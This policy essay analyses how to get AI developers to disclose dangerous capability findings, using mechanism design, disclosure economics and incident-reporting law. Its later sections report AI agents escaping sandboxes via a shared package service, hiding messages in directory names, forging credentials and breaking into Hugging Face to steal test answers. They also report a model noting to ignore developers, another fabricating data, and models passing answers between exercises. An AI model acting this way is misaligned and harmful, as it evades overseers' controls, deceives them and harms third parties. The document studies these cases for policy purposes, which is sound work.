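# Getting AI Developers to Disclose Dangerous Capabilities Truthfully: Audits, Penalties, Rewards and Legal Protection

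## The problem: findings that developers can hide

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Often nobody else sees the results unless the developer shares them, and sharing them can delay a launch, drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. A disclosure regime is a set of rules and payments meant to get such results, truthfully and in time, to people who can act on them. It may include reporting duties, audits, fines, rewards, and legal protection for those who come forward.

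A *capability finding* is a developer's evidence that a model can do something dangerous. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list such evidence among the things developers could report to governments, along with safety-test results and accidents. They argue that governments start with an "information deficit" and cannot set sensible rules until someone supplies the missing information.

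Accidents are easier to learn about than findings, because an accident usually has a victim. Even so, GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that existing laws did not bring recent accidents to light, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The public heard of them only from AI firms, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. A finding inside a lab has no victim yet, and the lab pays nearly everyone who knows about it.

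### How a finding arises

A model acquires dangerous abilities through training rather than explicit programming, so the developer has to discover them afterwards. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, devise tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer is supposed to delay release or further training until it has dealt with the risk.

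Getting the model to do its best takes work, which researchers call *elicitation*. Evaluators can give the model software tools, more time, repeated attempts or extra training, or test a version without the safety training that makes it refuse. Poor elicitation produces false negatives, in which the model fails a task and the evaluators wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

The size of this effect varies a lot from test to test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than published tests normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though on only twelve problems and with wide variation between models. On a software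 engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their maximum scores are unknown. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a lab that keeps last year's test budget will tend to understate this year's model's abilities by more than it understated those of last year's model.

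A strong test can turn up a finding suddenly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of work by Anthropic's own researchers with a new model. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had one in the morning. Anthropic had not trained it to produce attacks; the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

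Anthropic published that finding itself. If it had not, outsiders would have had little evidence of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview, but on copies that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic kept the logs of its internal tests, which consist of the transcripts, scores and working attacks.

### Four ways disclosure fails

The simplest way for a developer to hide a finding is to tell no one about it. The finding is still in the developer's logs, and an auditor or an employee could expose it.

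Delay is milder and probably more tempting. The developer reports the finding, but only after the launch, when customers already have the model. Some delay has a good reason. Carlini and colleagues withheld most details of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found because over 99% were still unrepaired and publication would have helped attackers. That justifies limiting who receives the details, but not keeping the existence of the finding from everybody.

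A developer can also file a misleading report in which every sentence is true. For example, it could run a hacking test with a small token budget and again with a large one, then report only the first result. A regulator can learn very little from a score without knowing the budget and tools used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI abilities, says that a capability claim without its test set-up "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an independent evaluation group, in which differences in elicitation on certain tasks mattered much more than differences between model versions.

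A developer may also have nothing to report because its testing was weak. If it never runs the expensive test, an auditor who reads all its logs will find no dishonesty. The failure may be innocent, since evaluators may not know the method that would have revealed the ability. It may also be deliberate. Nobody can fine a lab for hiding what it never found, so heavy penalties for hiding can push a lab to avoid the tests.

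### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is economists' general theory of how to get truthful reports from people who profit by lying. A mechanism is a rule that determines what happens to people based on what they report. Designing one is difficult because of *private information*, facts that one party knows and the others cannot check.

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which an object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its seller and either 20 or 100 dollars to a buyer, with even odds, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. This seemingly fair rule gives the seller a reason to lie. A seller who values the object at 0 and says so will get 10 dollars from one kind of buyer and 50 from the other, or 30 on average. If the same seller claims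 80, the first kind of buyer does not buy and the second pays 90, so the seller gets 45 on average.

A scheme is *incentive compatible* when no party can gain by lying. Myerson repairs the example by changing what happens when only one side is eager to trade (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100). The eager side gets the whole gain from the sale, but the mediator cancels one in six of these sales at random. The seller at 0 now earns $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth. The drawback is that a worthwhile sale falls through one time in twelve.

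The mediator cannot shift the price any further towards the eager side, because the other side would then lose by trading and would refuse. Any scheme must therefore meet a second demand, *willingness to take part*. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies both demands to AI: a provider that breaks the rules should expect to lose money by entering the market, and one that keeps them should still expect a profit. The paper proves that some rules cannot meet both demands. If a random mixture of two failing models can pass the test, a provider can get its licence by alternating between them.

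Mechanism designers rely heavily on the *revelation principle*. If a scheme produces an outcome when people lie, another scheme can produce the same outcome with everyone telling the truth. Suppose developers with a finding falsely report "nothing found" and launch on time. A regulator could get the same outcome with truthful reports by promising that developers who admit a finding may launch on time.

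Myerson's proof generalises the trick. A mediator asks for the truth, works out the lie each person would have told under the old rules, and hands out the result that lie would have brought. Since people already get that result by telling the truth, they gain nothing by lying. The honest scheme in the example is not a good one, but the principle is useful because it narrows the search. If no scheme that makes honesty people's best option can reach a goal, no other scheme can either. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* explains that researchers find the best honest scheme on paper and then translate it back into a realistic institution.

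### Evidence and mere assertion

A developer can easily tick a box marked "no dangerous capabilities found" whatever it has found, so the tick proves nothing. Schemes that depend on such statements exploit differences in what people want. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy with a large excess, which careful drivers accept and reckless ones refuse. Lipman (2023) points out in *Hotelling Lectures* that this method fails when everyone wants the same thing regardless of what they know. Developers are close to that case, because each would like the regulator to think its model harmless whether or not it has found a dangerous capability.

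Hard evidence offers another way in. Lipman's example is a pianist, who can prove the skill by playing, whereas someone who cannot play has no way of proving that, since a good pianist could hit wrong notes too. A working attack on a browser likewise proves that a model can produce one, and no log proves that a model can't. (Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, start from the same asymmetry in AI models under test, whose abilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited".)

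Cryptography can strengthen such evidence. Carlini and colleagues published hashes, short fingerprints computed from a document, for flaws they could not yet describe. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has altered the text since. But a hash cannot rule out that Anthropic is withholding other documents.

So a regulator can safely reward developers for reporting findings, as long as it rewards the evidence and not the claim. But a developer that says "We found nothing" is only making a claim, and it may be hiding logs that show otherwise. The regulator needs another way to get those logs, unless the developer's silence itself reveals that it is hiding something, as it would according to the argument economists call unraveling.

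The form of the report matters too, because the revelation principle needs an extra condition when reports include evidence. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) states that if A can pass for B, and B for C, then A must be able to pass for C. Lipman's example of pianists shows how this condition can fail. Suppose each pianist has time to play only one piece. A classical player can pass for an all-rounder, and an all-rounder can pass for a blues player, but the classical player cannot play the blues. With unlimited time, the all-rounder would play both styles, and the classical player could no longer pass for one. A form with room for only one headline score creates the same problem, which is a reason to ask for complete logs.

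A deeper objection to paying for damaging evidence is that the reward can defeat the purpose of collecting it. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) considers allocation problems, such as a dean deciding which department should get a new post. The dean might want to know which department has the weakest case, but the only reward the dean can offer a department for admitting this is a better chance of the post, and the dean wanted the information in order to lower that chance. A regulator of AI is in a better position because it can pay or charge developers money, which the dean cannot do with departments, and because it can use a finding for purposes other than restricting the developer, such as warning people whose software needs repair.

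### The reporting condition

Suppose a developer discovers, shortly before launch, that its new model can break into computer systems. Staying silent lets it keep its release date and sales and avoid lawsuits, which is worth 50 million dollars to it. This amount is H, the gain from hiding. Let q be the chance that audits, insiders or outsiders reveal the hidden finding. The penalty, F, is everything the developer then loses: fines, damages, contracts, and any part of H it has to give back. If the developer reports the finding itself, it pays r, the charge for self-reporting.

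A developer that reports gives up H and pays r. One that hides keeps H but loses F with probability q, an average loss of q times F. Reporting pays, or at least costs nothing extra, when

H + r ≤ qF

If H is $50 million and there is no charge for self-reporting, the penalty must be at least $500 million when the chance of discovery is one in ten, and $200 million when it is one in four. A $10 million charge for self-reporting raises these minimums to $600 million and $240 million.

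The 50 million is an invented figure, but developers do face this kind of loss. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms because of what it could do. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A less candid developer could have sold Mythos 5 to everyone.

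The inequality leaves out a lot. It treats a company as a single decision-maker that cares only about average profit, but a cautious board may fear a ruinous fine while an executive whose bonus depends on the launch may not. Some developers will report even when it costs them money. The developer may also be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full penalty. A firm worth 200 million dollars, for example, loses no more from a fine of 500 million than from one of 200 million. Finally, q is a guess, and it should be higher when more employees know about the finding.

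The inequality also covers only the choice between reporting now and hiding for good. Suppose the developer waits until after launch, keeps 30 million of its 50 million, and then files a report that the rules treat like any other. Unless discovery during the wait is a serious threat, the developer does better by waiting than by reporting promptly, however large the penalty for permanent silence. The inequality also does not address weak testing, because it assumes that a finding already exists.

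Still, it shows which term each instrument changes. Audits raise q, because someone from outside is allowed to read the logs. Penalties raise F. Leniency lowers r, to zero under an amnesty and below zero if the regulator pays the developer for reporting. Safe harbours, which are legal promises not to sue or punish those who meet stated conditions, lower H, because avoiding lawsuits is part of what a developer gains by staying silent. Bounties for employees and outside researchers also raise q, without an inspector. Purchasing conditions, under which a government buys only from developers that disclose, mainly raise F. If discovery would lose the developer a contract worth 200 million dollars, a one-in-ten chance of discovery adds 20 million dollars to the expected cost of hiding.

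## Would developers disclose without being required to?

If a developer keeps quiet about its tests, people may wonder why. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under the right conditions, such suspicion leads every seller with checkable information to disclose it, even when the news is bad and no law requires it. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. The result is called *unraveling* because sellers give up their silence one at a time.

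### Five developers

Suppose five developers, A to E, sell similar models. Each knows from testing how much damage its model will do to an average customer each year: $10 for A, $20 for B, and so on up to $50 for E. Customers know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to, and they pay a dollar less for every dollar of damage they expect. A developer can publish its test results, which customers can check, or say nothing.

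If all five developers say nothing, customers expect the average, $30, from each of them. A gains by publishing, because its customers will then expect $10 and pay $20 more. Once A has published, the average among the developers that haven't published rises, which gives the next one a stronger reason to publish.

| Still silent | Damage customers expect from a silent developer | Next to publish |
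|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $30 | A |
| B, C, D, E | $35 | B |
| C, D, E | $40 | C |
| D, E | $45 | D |
| E | $50 | nobody |

At first, D gains from silence, because customers expect $30 of damage from a model that does $40. It publishes only after A, B and C have published and customers suspect its model of being as bad as E's. E never gains by publishing, but once the other four have published, customers can work out its figure anyway.

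If this worked for dangerous capabilities, a disclosure regime would hardly need penalties. The developer that keeps $50 million by hiding a finding would keep nothing if regulators and customers treated its silence exactly like a confession. H would then be zero, and reporting without a charge would cost the developer no more than staying silent.

### Where the argument breaks down

AI developers are a poor fit for the conditions behind the result. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, and the market knows that the seller always has the information. The argument also requires that buyers can check the evidence and that they draw the right conclusion from silence.

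Uploading a test log takes little effort, but attackers may use the log, rivals may learn from it and a plaintiff's lawyer may cite it as evidence. Suppose these risks cost a developer $7 per customer. When only D and E are silent, customers expect $45 of damage from each, so D would gain $5 by publishing but lose $7. D therefore stays silent, and so does E. In AI, the cost of publishing is probably higher the more dangerous a lab's findings are. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) models a firm that knows whether its product is safe and can pay to prove it. The firm with the less safe product never pays, however small the cost.

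The audience may also not know whether a developer has anything to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with no news. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level of damage, and only one of each pair has run the test. Customers can't tell which. The five that never tested have nothing to publish, and their models do $30 of damage on average. If the tested D and E also publish nothing, the average for the seven silent developers is about $34. The tested A, B and C still gain by publishing, but D and E do not, since customers assume their models do $34 of damage, which is less than they actually do. AI labs are in a similar position. Outsiders know that the big labs test their models, but often not which tests they ran, how hard they tried to bring out an ability, or whether they finished before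 the launch.

The most serious problem is that unraveling starts with the safest seller proving that its product is safe, and no test log can prove that about an AI model. The most A can publish is a full log of its model failing a demanding test for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders need some expertise to tell this from the log of a weak test. If they can't, A gains little by publishing, and B's silence looks no worse than before. A working attack is conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous, but developers with that evidence would rather not show it.

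### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the remaining condition with a game much like the one above. One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the receiver or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. The unraveling argument implies that a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

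Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses, so hiding bad news was a sensible response. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

The customers of AI labs rarely get that kind of feedback, because a company that buys a model seldom learns what the developer knew at the time of sale. A VoxEU column about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence implies. For AI, a regulator could publish a list of standard tests and show which developers have released results for each. Even a few trusting buyers can weaken the incentive to disclose. When Daughety and Reinganum add to their model a small group of buyers who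 go on believing that the product is safe, both the safe firm and the less safe one earn more without disclosing.

Labs are more likely to publish flattering information than none. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people cope with labels that give only part of the truth. They recruited 330 people online for 30 rounds of judging skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, about ten US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and poor ones, called lemons in economics, were right 15% of the time.

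The experimenters varied the number of lemons (three, six or nine in ten) and what the labels showed. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. A seventh group, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified every lemon.

Accuracy scores helped people choose better AI systems but did not make them use AI more. With three lemons, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 more coins in each ten-round task than those who did not. The gain fell to about 24 coins with six lemons and to 8 with nine, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It shrank largely because more of the high-scoring systems were lemons, rising from one in eight when three of the ten systems were lemons to three in four when nine were.

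Full information raised earnings by about 91 coins per task in the worst market. Participants who had it still handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right nine times in ten. Participants without labels learned slowly. They saw after every round whether the answer was right, but kept overestimating the number of lemons when there were few and underestimating it when there were many.

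The experimenters attached the labels, so the study tested how buyers interpret disclosure, not whether sellers would offer it. It also measured usefulness rather than danger. Still, it gives some support to partial disclosure in a market where most products are sound, and much less where most are not.

### The same finding can alarm and impress

In the example of the five developers, everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, but people often disagree about whether an AI capability is bad news. A model that can break into computers worries a regulator, but it may impress a security company that wants to test its own defences, or an investor who sees it as a sign of technical leadership.

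A lab can be open about a dangerous capability while outsiders dispute how it handled the risk. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI launched a coding model in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. That rating means the model might help someone do serious damage, but it is also a good advertisement for a coding model. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without keeping to its own safety commitments, which California law had just made binding.

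This changes the reporting condition. Suppose announcing the $50 million finding would bring in $60 million of new business. H is then minus $10 million, and the developer will announce the finding even if nobody would otherwise have discovered it. A competitor whose model lacks the ability would like customers to believe its model has it too. It can't fake a working attack, but it can describe an ordinary result in alarming words, or publish its one success without saying how many attempts failed.

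Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because a lab that publishes no hacking results may have a dangerous model or merely a weak one. The incentive to disclose differs between dangers. Hacking ability comes with coding skill, which sells, whereas hardly any paying customer wants help making a pathogen, so labs will probably volunteer more about hacking than about biology. A regulator that judged labs' candour by the hacking results they publish could therefore overestimate their candour about biology.

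### Why a rival may not believe a warning

Competing labs have their own reason to doubt a lab's warning that the next generation of models is dangerous. If they slow down in response, the lab that gave the warning may gain ground.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models voluntary disclosure as a game between two labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab shows only the evidence that makes the danger look worse, it can damage trust in everything the two share.

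Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. It believes that the other lab would certainly warn of a real danger, but would also give a warning half the time when there was no danger. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate only to 18%. If the rival could check the evidence well enough that the other lab would risk a false warning only 5% of the time when there was no danger, the same warning would raise the estimate to 69%.

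The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is a problem for a lab with a long lead, which will probably see a new danger before any competitor has a model on which to repeat the test. An outside evaluator with access to the lab's model could verify the evidence instead, provided the rivals trust the evaluator.

Labs may fail to act together even when they believe a compelling warning. In what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, both labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting.

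Secrecy makes restraint harder in another way. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. For some levels of risk, the firms can restrain each other because each knows the other will respond if it speeds up. But a firm that can hide a new capability until deployment can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer that delay, the stronger the temptation to speed up.

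### What would happen if every lab published its research

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its "capability findings" at once. Gan uses the phrase to mean research results that make models stronger and that rivals can use, not evidence that a model is dangerous.

The model has three labs, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Faster research brings a lab to market earlier and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, before a lab will accept the delay. While the labs race, the required reduction is about 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize,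 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.0025 from the ordinary cost of waiting for profits.

Complete and immediate publication removes all but that last 0.0025. No lab can get ahead, because its rivals receive each result as soon as it does. All the labs also work from the same frontier, so each bears all of the hazard its research adds. They therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field then takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

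Gan names three ways real publication falls short. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, research kept private gives labs a reason to race again, and foreign rivals can read the results too. Labs also have little reason to publish first, since a lab that publishes alone gives away its lead. The result also gives little support to a narrower duty to report dangerous findings. Such a duty may help governments and defenders, but a lab that reports what its model can do but not how it built it keeps most of its advantage, and so most of its reason to hurry.

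### The voluntary record

Labs volunteer some unwelcome information. OpenAI published research on misalignment (models acting against their developers' or users' intentions) in 2025, and Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in 2026. But the events of September 2026 suggest that labs disclose some information only if outsiders find out.

On 4 September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework. It had disclosed its agents' break-in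 at Hugging Face in July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI distinguished the two because the break-in had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki posts looked like a research finding. OpenAI made that distinction itself, and nobody outside the company could question it until the researchers found the posts.

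The framework came out on 16 September with reports of six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One model searched public code repositories for leaked access keys and made up earnings data when it could not get the figures a user wanted. Another, still unreleased, wrote notes telling itself to ignore messages from developers; OpenAI found 27 such notes. Models also used an internal software store as a message board to pass answers between training exercises that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

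Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other companies, will take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay the details of any case, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. An employee whose bosses decide against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

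These deadlines are short, but a deadline that runs from the moment somebody flags a case does nothing about the months in which nobody notices it or nobody flags it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour that OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which outsiders most urgently need to know about, are also likely to go on the slowest track.

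The framework may not cover capability findings, because it applies to misalignment, and a model that writes a working attack at its user's request is following instructions. Readers also can't conclude much from a month without reports, since there may have been no incidents or OpenAI may have decided that none qualified. Sellers in Dye's model rely on the same kind of uncertainty to withhold information.

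A week before it published the framework, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, saying that AI systems that speed up AI research require "more than voluntary commitments", as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. On 29 September it joined Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the six companies to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. Its audits could raise the chance of discovery, but F would have to come from other laws or from lost trust and business.

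## Writing the duty to report

A law that requires developers to disclose must specify what triggers the duty to report, how soon the report is due, who receives it and what it must contain. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of each choice. OpenAI has published a timeline of the incident, and lawyers still disagree about whether any law required OpenAI to report it.

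### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public models from high-risk hacking, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. The agents could still install software through a shared service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used this service first to post messages to each other and then to get out of the sandboxes, and they searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

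The dates below come from OpenAI, except the date of the 27 June alert, which comes from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; an OpenAI team notices such access before the month ends |
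| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory breaks down, and later rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt service |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
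| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; the evaluators METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, whose notice still listed the model behind it as unknown, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated and did not mention that its staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May. That came out five weeks later, in the August report.

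### The definition in three American states

No general federal law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that American developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A few states require more. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply this definition to the Hugging Face incident and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

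Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only when these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from what the laws call a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than that.

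The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers, and an incident must meet three conditions to qualify. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but it is less clear whether they were being deceptive. Arnold and Llerena argue that the agents may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August account has evidence for both readings. Agents hid messages in directory names and forged administrator credentials, and one noted in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially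 outside intended scope". But directory names may have been the only place the agents could still write, and an agent can know that it is breaking a rule without deceiving anyone.

The part about evaluations is easier to satisfy. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking ability in a controlled setting, and nothing suggests that it expected an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of one that kills dozens of people, and that most improvements in AI add something to such risks anyway. A state attorney could respond by quoting OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But OpenAI wrote that after a long investigation, when a report would already have been overdue.

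According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. In November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no breakout so far that clearly met it.

Joining several uncertain conditions with "and" weakens a duty more than it may seem to. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks a case has a 60% chance of meeting each of the three conditions, and treats them as independent. The chance that it meets all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. In the running example, the penalty has to be at least $200 million when the chance of discovery is one in four. If the law covers the hidden case only 22% of the time, a purely legal penalty has to rise to about $930 million to have the same effect. California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, so a clearer definition is probably easier to pass than a $930 million fine.

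### The European definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the definition reproduced by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention deception or set a threshold of 50 deaths.

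OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act required this, because stolen credentials and copied code may not count as serious harm to property. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act covered this case but may not cover future ones.

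Unreleased models may fall outside the Act's duties for a different reason. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, shows how three of the Act's definitions combine. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A lab that keeps a model to itself can therefore argue that the Act's duties have not begun, even if the model breaks into computers. The Act may apply more clearly to the Hugging Face case because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not purely a research model, but a future break-in may involve only a research model.

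The Commission may still get around this. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. In December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who argue that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

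In the meantime, developers interpret "serious incident" for themselves. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had not formally reported two other episodes: its agents' takeover of the German wiki and their activity on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw in connection with RubyGems. OpenAI says it could not confirm this and that the agents did harmless tasks there. Euractiv infers that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. An official report would have given the AI Office grounds to question the company's account.

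### Knowing the risk before reporting it

Under the American definition, a developer has to report an incident only once it knows that the incident demonstrates greatly increased risk, but governments want the report in order to learn how great the risk is. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the findings of an investigation a condition for starting one. Better wording of the definition's three parts would not fix this problem. The definition also favours developers that investigate little, since they will seldom find grounds to report.

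A drafter can avoid this circularity by making the duty depend on events that an engineer on shift can see. Examples are an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox meant to have no internet access, an agent using credentials nobody gave it, or a model producing a working attack on widely used software. None of these requires a judgment about the agent's intentions or the likelihood of a catastrophe. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

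The last of those examples is a capability finding, and all four laws would probably fail to cover it. If the model in the running example stays in its sandbox and follows its instructions, nobody has been harmed and no model has deceived anyone, so there is no incident to report. The developer may have to describe its risk assessments when it releases the model, but the incident rules do not require it to report the finding when it makes it, so it can comply with them fully without disclosing the $50 million secret.

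### Wider duties and what they cost

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. As recently as 2025, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* recommended a mandatory regime only for incidents after deployment, which would not have covered the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena want more attention paid to unreleased models because developers are usually the first to use their own strongest models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

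The obvious drawback of a duty to report every breach is the number of reports. If a lab runs two million agent sessions a month and an agent breaks a sandbox rule in one session out of 20,000, the regulator would receive 100 reports a month from that lab alone. Most would be trivial, and the one that mattered could go unread. Near misses are also harder to define than accidents, so cautious lawyers will report everything while bolder ones report nothing.

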